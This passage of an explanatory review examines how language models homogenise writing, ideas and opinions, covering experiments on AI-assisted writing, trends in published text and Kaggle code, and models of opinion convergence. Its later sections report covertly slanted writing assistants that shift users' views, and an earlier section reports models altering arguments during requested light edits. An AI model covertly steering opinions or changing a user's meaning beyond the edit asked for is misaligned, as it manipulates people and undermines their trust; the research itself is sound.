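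The human figure of 65.3% probably overstates how much ordinary people differ, because editors invited these writers, and editors have good reason to choose people who will disagree in a debate. Nine people picked at random might have produced several versions of the hygiene argument. The models' 3.4% may also be too low, because choosing one representative argument per model removes any variety among that model's essays.

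An editor's selection of essays is more like a set that a model wrote when told to vary them. In that comparison, the gap in unique rates is much smaller, and Gemini's rate is higher than the human rate, although the models still miss many of the human arguments. The editors' choice of opposing views also matters less when comparing writers who reached the same conclusion. In 16 debates with at least three such writers, 41.0% of the humans' supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. Editors may also have chosen writers with different expertise, but their choices are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

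Kim and colleagues also tested two reward models on essays with common and unique arguments. Both models scored the common arguments higher in 66–75% of debates. Preference training would amplify this kind of reward gap.

### Training and prompting for variety

One remedy, from GX-Chen and colleagues, is to rescale the rewards so that training gives substantial probability to every high-scoring answer, including initially rare ones. In the lease example, if raters liked both readings equally, adding 0.04 to the reward of the rarer one would turn the 60/40 split into 50/50. The researchers report that their method made language models' answers more diverse and improved the models' performance, while keeping quality high.

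*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes dividing each answer's reward by its current probability, so that a rare answer receives a larger reward than a common one of the same quality. Developers can also change the training examples. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which favours good but rare answers when selecting data for preference training. These methods still depend on the ratings, so an answer that raters undervalue is likely to stay rare.

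Users can change only the prompt. When Wenger and Kenett told models to be as novel and bold as possible, the models' lists became more varied. The average distance between them rose from 0.46 to 0.58, still well below the human 0.74. Individual originality also rose slightly. Telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also increased the distance, to 0.49, so some of the gain may come from giving any unusual instruction.

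Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, such as telling the model that it was a poet who avoids clichés. With the two most effective rewordings, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4, but this rise could have been due to chance. They did not test whether the rewordings made the metaphors better or worse.

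Zhang and colleagues propose asking a model for several answers at once, with a probability for each, so that users can choose from a list instead of receiving only the default answer. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this with a plain request to list as many answers as the model could. On simple questions, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 77.6% with Zhang and colleagues' original prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. In other versions of the prompts, adding probabilities sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, so most of the benefit seems to come from asking for a list.

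A prompt that gives one user more varied ideas may not increase variety across a population. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that prompting could make individual ideas more novel, but different models' ideas still clustered around digital technology. In an earlier round of the census, Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit. They named 12 different fruits, up from four when the prompt did not say "unusual", but 44% of the answers were durian and another 34% rambutan.

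## Experiments on people who write with AI

A model's default answer can shape a person's work even if the person copies none of it. A writer who asks for an idea may build the whole draft around the one the model gives. Someone who accepts a suggested phrase gives up whatever they were about to type, and someone who asks for a light edit may get back a different argument.

### Starting from a suggested idea

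Doshi and Hauser reported the best-known early experiment in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024). They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third wrote without AI. Another third could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Of those who could ask for ideas, 88.4% requested at least one. Another 600 people then rated the stories.

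Stories by writers who had access to five AI-generated ideas were rated 8.1% higher for novelty than stories written without AI, and 9.0% higher for usefulness (how well the story suited its audience and how publishable it was). The gains went mainly to writers who had done poorly on a short test of verbal creativity, while those who had done best gained little.

Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by comparing each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one AI-generated idea raised similarity by 0.87 points and access to five raised it by 0.72. Scores for stories written without AI spanned 8.1 points, so the increases were 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) describes these percentages as increases in the similarity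 scores themselves, which makes the effect sound much larger than it was.

Stories by writers with AI access were also about four points closer to an AI idea than unassisted stories were. Doshi and Hauser interpret this as anchoring, in which a starting point limits what a person considers afterwards. But a writer might have followed the AI's idea because it was better than their own. A review of creativity research, *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, concludes that the evidence does not establish a single anchoring mechanism. Access to more ideas hardly reduced this similarity to AI ideas, perhaps because they all came from the same model.

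### Accepting suggestions while typing

Doshi and Hauser's writers had to ask for an idea, whereas autocomplete makes suggestions unprompted. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested the effect of autocomplete on 60 Indian and 58 American participants. They wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen group in each country saw a suggestion from GPT-4o in grey whenever they paused for a tenth of a second, and could press Tab to accept it.

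The paper illustrates the concern with an invented writer who is thinking of the Indian actor Shah Rukh Khan but accepts the AI's suggestion of "Sylvester Stallone". In the experiment, the suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans. Some of them changed what they wrote about, for example by choosing Western foods, but Indian participants also began to describe their own food and festivals as a Western outsider might. The suggestions improved efficiency more for American participants than for Indian participants.

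The groups were small, with 24 Indian participants writing without AI. Participants were paid crowdworkers who had to reach a minimum word count, which gave them a reason to accept the AI's suggestions. The researchers tried to limit this by making participants type at least one character before the next suggestion appeared.

### Letting AI write the essay

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 a chat window with GPT-4o mini to use however they wished.

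The researchers classed 28 of the 55 participants as light users. These participants said that AI had generated less than 40% of their text, and the chat logs were consistent with this. Twelve of them had refused to use AI for their essay at all. The other 27 participants relied on it heavily.

An AI judge then sorted the essays by whether they argued for the proposition, argued against it or stayed neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without AI. This is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 30% to 51%. Heavy users' essays also contained about half as many pronouns, because they drew less on personal experience. On a map of the essays' embeddings, heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster, while light users' essays were spread out among those written without AI. Heavy users felt their essays were less creative and less in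 their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote without AI.

Participants chose how heavily to use the AI, which weakens the claim that using it made their essays neutral. Someone with no strong view about money and happiness may be more willing to let AI write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. The questionnaire before the task covered writing habits and attitudes to AI but not the essay question, so it cannot show whether heavy users started out undecided.

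The reported test leaves out the light users. A fairer test would compare all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not, because access was assigned at random. If the heavy users were simply the people who were already undecided, the light users should have been more opinionated than the control group, and the two differences would roughly cancel out in this comparison.

A rise in neutral essays also doesn't always mean less variety, because if neutrality was uncommon, its spread can make the mix of positions more even. The clustering of the essays is more direct evidence of homogenisation, though it has the same self-selection problem.

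### Asking AI for an edit

Abdulhai and colleagues also tested how AI revises essays in which the writer has already made an argument. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same first drafts to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with and without the expert's comments, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

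The students' revisions changed the essays' embeddings slightly and in different directions, while the models' changed them more and mostly in the same direction. When asked for a general revision, all three models used 40–60% fewer pronouns and 57–90% more adjectives, whereas the students' use of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5%. The models also tended to make the essays more favourable to self-driving cars.

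Abdulhai and colleagues report that the revised essays were less diverse. A shared direction of change would not by itself make the essays more alike, because if every essay moved the same distance in the same direction, they would be as far apart as before.

Even a request to fix grammar could change an argument. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the student's reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", but kept the conclusion and dropped the "perhaps".

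The paper says that the models made large changes even when told to make minimal edits, but its "minimal" prompt was an instruction to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count. Without the expert's comments, GPT-5-mini and Gemini shifted the embeddings by 0.24 and 0.35 under that prompt, but by only 0.05 and 0.04 under the grammar prompt. A request limited to grammar therefore seems to preserve much more of the original. However, embeddings are poor at detecting negation, so a small shift could hide a reversal like Claude Haiku's.

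### The size of the effect across studies

Experiments measure similarity on different scales. To combine them in a meta-analysis, researchers convert each result into a standardised difference:

d = (average with AI − average without AI) / s

Here s is the typical spread of scores within a group. Hedges' g is the same quantity with a small correction for small samples.

Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, found that people working with AI produced less diverse ideas, with an average effect on diversity of g = −0.86. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026) gives their average effect as d = 0.334, where a positive value indicates homogenisation because the analysis measured similarity instead of diversity.

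If similarity scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.86 means the average AI-assisted text is more similar to the rest of its group than about 81% of unassisted texts are to theirs. For an effect of 0.334, the figure is 63%, and with no effect it would be 50%.

The earlier estimate combines only six experiments from four studies, with 1,017 participants. Its 95% confidence interval is −1.33 to −0.40, and the average shrinks to −0.66 without one outlying result. One of the four studies also appears to compare people's stories with stories by 60 language models, which would measure how alike the models are rather than how they affect writers. Including it could exaggerate the average effect, but this cannot explain the whole gap between the meta-analyses, because the estimate remains at least as far from zero as −0.655 whichever single result is left out.

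The choice of s may also explain the gap. Suppose AI raises similarity by one point. If individual scores typically vary by three points, d is 0.33. If a researcher first averages several scores for each person, chance differences partly cancel out and the spread might shrink to one point. Then d is 1, although AI raised similarity by the same amount.

The effect also varies between tasks and groups. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared pools of AI-generated ideas with pools of human ideas in five datasets. The AI ideas were less diverse in all five, but the effect ranged from 0.38 to 5.54, even when similarity was measured the same way. In Holzner and colleagues' analysis, chance did not explain about 94% of the variation between the diversity results. An average of such different results poorly predicts the effect in any one workplace. The later and smaller figure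 is the better guide to the typical creative experiment, because it draws on many more studies and publication bias does not explain it.

De Rooij and Biskjaer found a stronger effect when people had to solve a defined problem than when almost any answer would do. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, gives the examples of improving public transport and listing creative uses for a paperclip. People may rely more on AI suggestions when they need a workable solution. Much professional writing also addresses a defined problem, but these studies tested creative work, so they do not show how large the effect would be on a lawyer's advice.

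### Changing the assistant or the person's role

Some experiments test whether a different way of working with AI can preserve variety. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, had people write a short argumentative essay and a short creative one. Some had no AI, some had either ChatGPT or Claude, and some had both, with different roles. For the argumentative essay, one assistant raised counterarguments while the other commented on logic and evidence. The assistants gave brief feedback and left the writing to the participant. Of 419 people recruited, 247 produced two usable essays.

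The researchers had a model extract the main points from each essay, then compared the embeddings of those points. Average similarity was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The difference between one assistant and two could have been due to chance (p = 0.065), though the averages suggest that the second restored almost all the lost variety. The experiment also changed the number of models and their roles together, so it cannot show which mattered. Quality scores rose by similar amounts with one assistant and with two, but people with two more often felt overwhelmed or confused.

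Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, changed what the person did. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on the next. On the second day, they randomly assigned each student to one of three workflows:

- **AI leads:** ChatGPT supplied the idea, outline, draft and edits, and the student could only approve or reject them.
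- **Shared work:** The student and ChatGPT worked together at every stage.
- **Human planning:** The student devised the idea and outline alone, then ChatGPT drafted and edited the story.

Similarity to the group's average story was 0.779 when AI led, 0.743 with shared work and 0.710 with human planning. The stories students wrote without AI on the first day scored 0.647, but the conditions were different and everyone wrote without AI first, so practice or fatigue could have contributed to that difference. The comparison among the three AI workflows is more reliable.

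When AI led, each story mixed more genres, but the mixes were more similar across stories. Genre similarity was 0.592, compared with 0.533 under human planning and 0.532 without AI. Stories planned by humans were therefore about as varied in genre as those written without AI, but their embeddings were less varied. Students who planned their own stories took about as long overall as those who let AI lead.

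Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, passed each story through a chain of contributors. One planned it, another wrote it, and others reviewed and revised it twice. Some chains used only people, some used only GPT-4 Turbo, and the rest used AI for every role except one, which a person filled. The study collected 427 versions of stories, and 227 people rated them.

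The all-AI stories scored higher for creativity, at 5.10 out of 7 compared with 4.35 for the all-human stories. Their diversity, measured by pairwise distance, was 0.19, compared with 0.53. When a person filled one role in an AI chain, the diversity of the final stories depended heavily on which role it was:

| The person's role | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Revising | 0.401 |
| Planning | 0.358 |
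| Writing the first draft | 0.278 |
| Reviewing | 0.214 |

Human reviewers added little variety because the AI reviser made little use of their comments. Human drafts added variety, but later AI revisions removed much of it. AI revisions removed less of the variety from human plans, probably because AI revisers mostly reworded and elaborated the story and seldom replaced its events. Human revisers made bigger changes, and no AI worked on the text after them. Stories with a human reviser had the lowest average creativity rating of the four groups, 4.54, but the differences were not statistically significant.

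None of these roles restored the diversity of the all-human chains. In both studies that varied the human role, people seemed to preserve more variety when they chose the idea themselves than when they approved or commented on an AI's choice. This fits the account of delegation, because writers who plan a piece make many choices that they would otherwise leave to the model. But both studies concern fiction and used models that are now old, and Li and colleagues used a single model for the all-AI baseline in their chains. A writer using several current models might start from more varied drafts.

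### After people stop using AI

In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) followed 61 students for a week and tested them again after a month. All of them worked without AI on the first and seventh days. On the five days in between, 31 used ChatGPT for tasks such as finding new uses for everyday objects or adding features to a product, while the other 30 continued without it.

Students who used ChatGPT had better ideas while they had access to it, but most of the advantage disappeared on the seventh day. Their ideas were also more alike than those of the other students, and this difference lasted longer. The average similarity between ideas had been almost the same in the two groups at the start, at 0.35 and 0.36. On day 30, when everyone listed uses for a sponge without AI, it was 0.39 among the former ChatGPT users and 0.33 among the others.

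This is suggestive, but with about 30 people in each group, a few students with unusually typical ideas could account for much of the gap. The paper is also inconsistent about the quality of ideas on day 30. Its text reports no difference between the groups, but one of its tables shows significantly higher novelty for the former ChatGPT users.

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) also found that people who received strategies from a language model produced less varied ideas, both while they had its help and afterwards. De Rooij and Biskjaer combined the studies that tested people on a new task after AI use and found signs of a lasting effect, but they call the evidence preliminary, and there were few such studies.

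If the effect lasts, the cause may be ordinary learning. Students who spent five days reading the same book of brainstorming tips might also have more similar ideas a month later. The control group in Liu and colleagues' experiment had no shared source, so the study cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of seeing similar examples. An experiment that gave one group a chatbot and another a shared set of ideas written by people could separate these effects.

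## Changes in published text and code since ChatGPT

People who post stories on Reddit, or papers on arXiv (a site where scientists share work before journals publish it), choose their own subjects and tools, unlike participants in an experiment. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) examined such texts from before and after ChatGPT's release, then tested how AI rewriting affects people's prose. The paper's three studies draw on seven datasets and more than 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in August 2026.

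### Writing style over time

The first study, by Sourati and colleagues, covers 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 articles from Patch (a US network of local news sites) and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers on arXiv. The researchers scored the complexity of each text's language and calculated the scores' variance for each month from 2018. They then fitted a trend that could jump or change slope when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

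In all three collections, variance began to fall or fell faster after ChatGPT's release. The arXiv abstracts were already growing more uniform, and that earlier trend accounts for more than a third of the later rate of decline. On Patch, much of the fall was a sudden drop at the time of the release. That is odd if AI was the cause, because reporters would have taken up ChatGPT gradually.

To connect the decline with AI use, the researchers estimated how much of each month's text came from AI using Binoculars, a program that flags text that is unusually predictable to language models. The estimated share of AI text helped to predict the variance in later months on arXiv and Reddit, but not on Patch. The Reddit result is tentative because the model used data from the previous 20 months, which meant estimating about 40 coefficients from about 60 usable months. There is also some risk of circularity,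 since people who write conventionally produce predictable text too, which Binoculars could mistake for AI text. Binoculars rarely flags human writing in benchmark tests, but even a few false alarms can distort the estimate when AI text is uncommon.

### What rewriting keeps and removes

A controlled test avoids these timing problems. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 arXiv abstracts, all older than ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 polish them. The variance in complexity fell by 21–50%.

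That range matches the statistically significant results for one prompt, an instruction to rephrase the text. Gemini's rephrasing of the Reddit stories reduced variance by only 16%, which could be due to chance. With an instruction to correct syntax and grammar, variance fell by 18–25% in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, Llama 3 increased the variance of the arXiv abstracts by 23%, but only one of the study's two statistical tests found that rise significant.

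The models largely kept the core content. Similarity scores between the embeddings of each original and its rewritten version were above 0.95 in 87% of cases. These scores can stay high even when a rewrite reverses an argument, but the published examples also support the finding. In one story, a narrator strains against squeaking straps. All twelve rewritten versions keep the struggle and the squeak, although the academic one includes the phrase "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained".

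People's writing also contains clues about who they are. The second study used texts whose writers' age, gender, politics, personality, empathy or moral values were on record. The researchers trained programs to infer these traits from the original texts, then ran them on the AI-rewritten versions. The table gives the programs' average F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text | Random guessing |
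|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 |
| Political affiliation | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 |

A fall of six or seven points is substantial because the programs were never much better than guessing. Rewriting removed between a third and a half of their advantage over chance for most traits, and about 85% of it for age. The new errors were also skewed. For example, the programs more often misclassified Republican authors as Democrats and younger authors as older.

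Some of this loss may come from the design of the test. The programs were trained on unedited prose, and programs trained on rewritten texts might have found other clues. The third study therefore looked at individual clues. A link between gender and negative-emotion words largely disappeared after rewriting, while the link between such words and neuroticism remained intact. Some of the clues that the paper counts as lost were very weak to begin with. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell only from 0.064 to 0.055, but that was enough to make it no longer statistically significant.

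### Wording and method in code

The trends on Reddit, Patch and arXiv concern only style, so they cannot show whether people's ideas also converged. Burtch measured both style and ideas in 61,565 public entries to 285 Kaggle contests between 2019 and mid-2026. He compared entries only within each contest, so that changes of topic did not affect the result.

He began with the random seed. When ChatGPT came out, about 42% of the contest entries that set a seed used the number 42, and the share was already growing by 0.31 percentage points a month. After the release, monthly growth rose by 0.92 points, and the share reached 91.9% in May 2026. Outside contests, the share passed 70% in early 2026 in a broad sample of machine-learning code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work.

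For the rest of the code, Burtch removed comments, masked the seeds and measured distance in two ways. He captured syntax by counting each piece of code and each pair of neighbouring pieces, giving less weight to those that appear in many entries. He captured approach with an embedding model trained to find code that does a similar job.

He then checked whether the two measures separate wording from method. He wrote 25 small programs, using five sets of variable names for each of five machine-learning methods, and calculated the average distances between the programs.

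| Pair of programs | Distance in syntax | Distance in approach |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, different names | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Different methods, same names | 0.10 | 0.27 |

Each measure responded mainly to the difference it was meant to detect. The test was easy, though, because the programs differed in only one respect at a time. Contestants may differ in subtler ways, such as how they combine several models, and the test does not show whether the embeddings would detect such differences.

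In the real entries, the average pairwise distance in syntax was steady at about 0.78 before ChatGPT, and its trend then turned downwards by 0.0017 a month. For approach, the estimated fall was 0.0007 a month, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Approaches may still have become less varied, because the 95% confidence interval includes a fall of 0.0021 a month, steeper than the estimate for syntax. The effective rank, which reflects how many independent directions the entries vary in, is firmer evidence that approaches stayed as varied as before. For syntax it fell by 0.16 a month relative to its earlier trend, and for approach it rose slightly, though not significantly.

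Burtch also estimated AI use directly, by training a program to recognise the comments that AI assistants write in code. The share of entries it labelled as containing such comments rose from about 1% to about 17% by mid-2026. Contests where this share was ten percentage points higher had an average syntax distance 0.017 lower and a distance in approach 0.009 lower. The association with approach was weaker but statistically significant. The share had no significant association with the effective rank for approach, and contests that attract AI users may differ in other ways. Even so, AI may have narrowed the contestants' methods a little.

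### What happens when people delegate the substance

The pattern of convergence fits Burtch's account, in which only the choices people delegate to AI converge. Variable names, software libraries and routine functions for loading data or drawing charts became more alike, but calls to machine-learning algorithms, which contestants are more likely to specify, did not. Numeric settings didn't converge either. Few people would dictate all of them in a prompt, but contestants may adjust them afterwards to improve their scores.

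Burtch inferred which choices people had delegated to AI by looking at which ones had converged. To test this directly, researchers would need the prompts, so that they could first sort the choices by whether people had delegated them and then check which became more alike.

The account also predicts what should happen when people delegate the substance. Suppose that lawyers who read the ambiguous lease unaided split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% among its four readings. A share q of them then leave the question to an assistant that always gives the most popular reading. That reading's share rises to 0.4 + 0.6q, and the other three shrink in proportion to 1 − q. The chance that two randomly picked lawyers differ becomes:

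D = 1 − (0.4 + 0.6q)² − 0.14(1 − q)²

D falls from 0.70 when no lawyers delegate to 0.68 when a tenth do, 0.48 when half do and 0.12 when nine-tenths do. The last tenth to delegate reduces variety almost five times as much as the first tenth.

If the assistant's default is instead the rarest reading, the first lawyers to delegate make the profession more varied, because they add support to a view that few people held. D does not drop below its starting value until 36% of lawyers delegate. A study done while few people delegate the substance could therefore find no convergence, or even more variety, and be a poor guide to what happens once most do.

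Convergence in method would probably matter more than convergence in variable names. Kaggle's organisers score entries on public test data during a contest and on hidden data at the end. Across 129 contests, Burtch found that scores fell more between the public and hidden data in contests where entries were more alike. Similarity in approach seemed to matter more to this drop than similarity in syntax, but he could not reliably separate the two. Most of the variation in similarity comes from differences between the contests' tasks, so the pattern may have little to do with AI.

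Ideas in college applications may already be converging. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues (*The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*) compared personal statements by 372,793 applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The variety of words increased while the variety of ideas fell, both within and between essays. Three controlled experiments linked the same pattern to AI use. This pattern is nearly the reverse of the Kaggle result.

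Delegation could explain the loss of ideas if applicants ask an assistant what to say about themselves as well as how to say it. It less easily explains the greater variety of words, unless every applicant now draws on the same larger vocabulary. Moon and colleagues point to a different mechanism, which is that varied wording tends to go with varied ideas in people's writing, but this link is weaker or reversed in AI writing. Raters judged the later essays more creative, so readers may not notice the loss of ideas.

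### Scientific articles and news

Scientific articles also seem to have become more alike. *AI与人* ("AI and People"; 刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on a *Nature* news feature, describes a study of more than 400,000 articles in Web of Science, an index of scholarly journals. The study found that since ChatGPT's release, authors had each published more articles, and the articles had become more similar in content and language.

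The increase in output could explain some of the similarity in content. A researcher who turns one project into three papers instead of two adds another text that closely resembles the others, whether or not they use AI to write it. Papers would also become more similar if research shifted towards fewer topics.

In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) identified the words that a model overuses in news text and then looked for them in real articles. He split up to 100,000 news sentences per language in half, had GPT-4.1-mini complete them, and compared the opening words of its endings with those of the human endings. In English, "emphasize" appeared 5,180 times in the model's endings and 16 times in the human ones. The model also overused verbs with a similar meaning in 24 of the 34 languages.

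Juzek then compared news from 2020–2021 with news from 2023–2024. The 20 words the model most overuses in each language became more common in 26 of the 34 languages, and their frequency rose by an average of 15.1% across all 34. Comparison words, which the model uses about as often as people do, became 4.5% less common. In ten languages with records back to 2012, selected AI-favoured words had been fairly stable in frequency until 2022.

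The rise was 25.5% in English and 70.8% in German, but the same measure fell by more than 20% in Persian, Japanese and Korean. The mix of news sources in the collection changes from year to year, and sentences are not labelled by source. The figure for any one language could reflect the changing mix, so the pattern across languages is better evidence. The change in news is also much smaller than the change in science, where Thelwall (2025) found that "delve" became 1,500% more common between 2022 and 2024. Many of the overused words are rare in human writing, so a 15% rise affects few sentences.

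News articles can use "emphasize" more often without becoming less varied, and Juzek does not claim that languages are becoming more alike overall. He reports that Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025), in *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization*, also found more AI-style vocabulary in English news but no clear evidence of homogenisation. The case for homogenisation was also weakest in the news articles from Patch. Sourati and colleagues suggest that editors already hold news writing to common standards, which would leave less variety for AI to remove.

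### Changes in who writes

A body of writing can become more uniform because different people are contributing to it, even if nobody changes their style. AI may have changed who publishes in science. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that language models speed up the production of papers and lower barriers for researchers who are not native English speakers. If those researchers now publish more and use AI to polish their English, the scientific literature could become more uniform.

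*Generative AI as a Linguistic Equalizer in Global Science* (2025) used 5.65 million articles to compare AI-assisted papers from non-English-speaking countries with unassisted ones. After ChatGPT's release, the style of the assisted papers moved closer to that of US authors. Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell (2025), in *Bridging Language Barriers*, found that native and non-native speakers also converged in the diversity of their vocabulary. Both changes are homogenisation by definition, but they also remove a disadvantage for authors whom reviewers used to mark down for their English.

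Newcomers may account for part of the convergence on Kaggle, but experienced contestants changed as well. Burtch repeated his analysis with only those contestants who had entered before ChatGPT's release, comparing each person's later entries with their earlier ones. Their average distance from other entries still fell by 0.032 in syntax, compared with the fall of about 0.06 implied by the overall trend. Their distance in approach hardly changed.

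A general change in fashion is another possible cause, since some of these trends began before ChatGPT. But that would have affected people whether or not they used AI, and *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) found that researchers who used GPT moved markedly towards its style after ChatGPT's release, while the writing of those who did not was more stable. Researchers chose whether to use GPT, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the result is easier to explain if AI caused much of the change. AI could also have strengthened existing fashions, as it seems to have done with the number 42.

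### Writers who avoid sounding like AI

According to 刘, a growing number of people deliberately avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI, because they worry that readers will think a machine wrote their text. This could slow convergence in wording, but only for the features that writers recognise. Juzek cites research in which the best-known AI words declined after they drew public attention, while other words that models overuse kept spreading. Avoidance also makes AI use harder to track, since a fall in the use of "delve" may mean only that people have learned to edit it out of AI output.

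Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, doubts that the long-term result will be uniformity. 刘 reports Acerbi's view that globalisation has reduced variety on some large-scale measures, such as the number of languages, while new cultures have kept appearing on a smaller scale. 刘 adds that culture resists excessive uniformity because people want to be distinctive.

One result from Kaggle fits this view, since syntax converged most among entries that were already conventional and least among the most unusual ones. But people can try to be distinctive only in choices they notice they are making. Few programmers care whether their random seed is original, and a lawyer who asks an assistant what a clause means may never learn that it could be read in other ways.

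## Whether people's opinions converge

People can write similar documents and still hold different opinions. To find out whether opinions are converging, researchers have to ask people what they think and compare the spread of answers with and without AI. Most experiments report only the average answer, which can change a lot even when people disagree as much as before.

### The average and the spread

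Suppose five lawyers rate how strongly the law should protect tenants who sublet, and answer 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 out of 100. If an assistant persuades each to raise their answer by 10, the average rises to 60 but the answers are as far apart as before. If each instead moves a tenth of the way towards 50, the answers become 14, 32, 50, 68 and 86. The average stays at 50, but the variance falls by 19%, from 800 to 648.

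The second case follows a simple model. An assistant takes a position m, and each person moves a fraction λ of the way from their own opinion x towards it:

x' = (1 − λ)x + λm

The term λm is the same for everyone, so it moves the average without affecting the spread. The distance between any two people shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ. Variance depends on squared distances, so it shrinks by a factor of (1 − λ)², which is 0.81 when λ is 0.1. An assistant at 90 would raise the lawyers' average to 54, while one at 50 would leave it at 50, but both would reduce the variance by 19%. After ten rounds, the variance would have fallen by 88% if nothing moved people back towards their earlier views between rounds.

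Using different assistants would reduce this convergence only slightly. If each lawyer gets an assistant at random, and the assistants' positions vary as much as the lawyers' own, the variance of the lawyers' opinions still falls by 18%. The differences between assistants add back only λ², or 1% of the original variance.

It matters much more whether the assistant's position depends on the user's. If the assistant is k times as far from the average opinion as the user is, the variance is multiplied by (1 − λ + λk)².

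| Position of the assistant | k | Change in variance when λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally far out on the opposite side from the user | −1 | −36% |
| At the average, for every user | 0 | −19% |
| Halfway between the average and the user | 0.5 | −10% |
| The same as the user's | 1 | None |
| Twice as far out as the user | 2 | +21% |

Real people may not all move by the same fraction. Someone who finds an argument absurd may ignore it or move the other way.

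### Assistants with a deliberate slant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to produce arguments either for or against social media.

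In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The two assistants moved average opinion by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, in opposite directions. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, so they had not simply let the assistant write for them.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes both designs in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some received AI suggestions that favoured testing, and some first read a list of the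 AI's arguments. The suggestions shifted opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than the list did.

This suggests that writing with the assistant shifts opinions more than the arguments alone do. People may, for instance, adjust their opinions to match what they have just written. But opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of users who accepted no suggestions, so reading the suggestions may be enough.

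The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The views of those given a slanted AI assistant moved towards the AI's position, while the views of those without one did not move. The researchers warned some participants about the slant before they wrote and told others straight afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Few people noticed the slant without being told. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those with the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

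These results are strong evidence of persuasion, but they don't establish that opinions became less varied. If the average started at 3 and the assistant argued for 5, a shift of half a point would mean λ = 0.25 in the model, and the variance would fall by 44%. If everyone moved up by half a point instead, the variance would not change. The average is the same in both cases, so the researchers would need to compare the spread of opinions in each group.

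Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could decide an election. That is a good reason to worry about a shift in average opinion, whether or not opinions also converge.

The researchers also chose the direction of the slant. If half a population used the favourable assistant from the 2023 experiment and half used the critical one, the gap between the halves would raise the variance by about 4%, assuming the spread within each half stayed the same.

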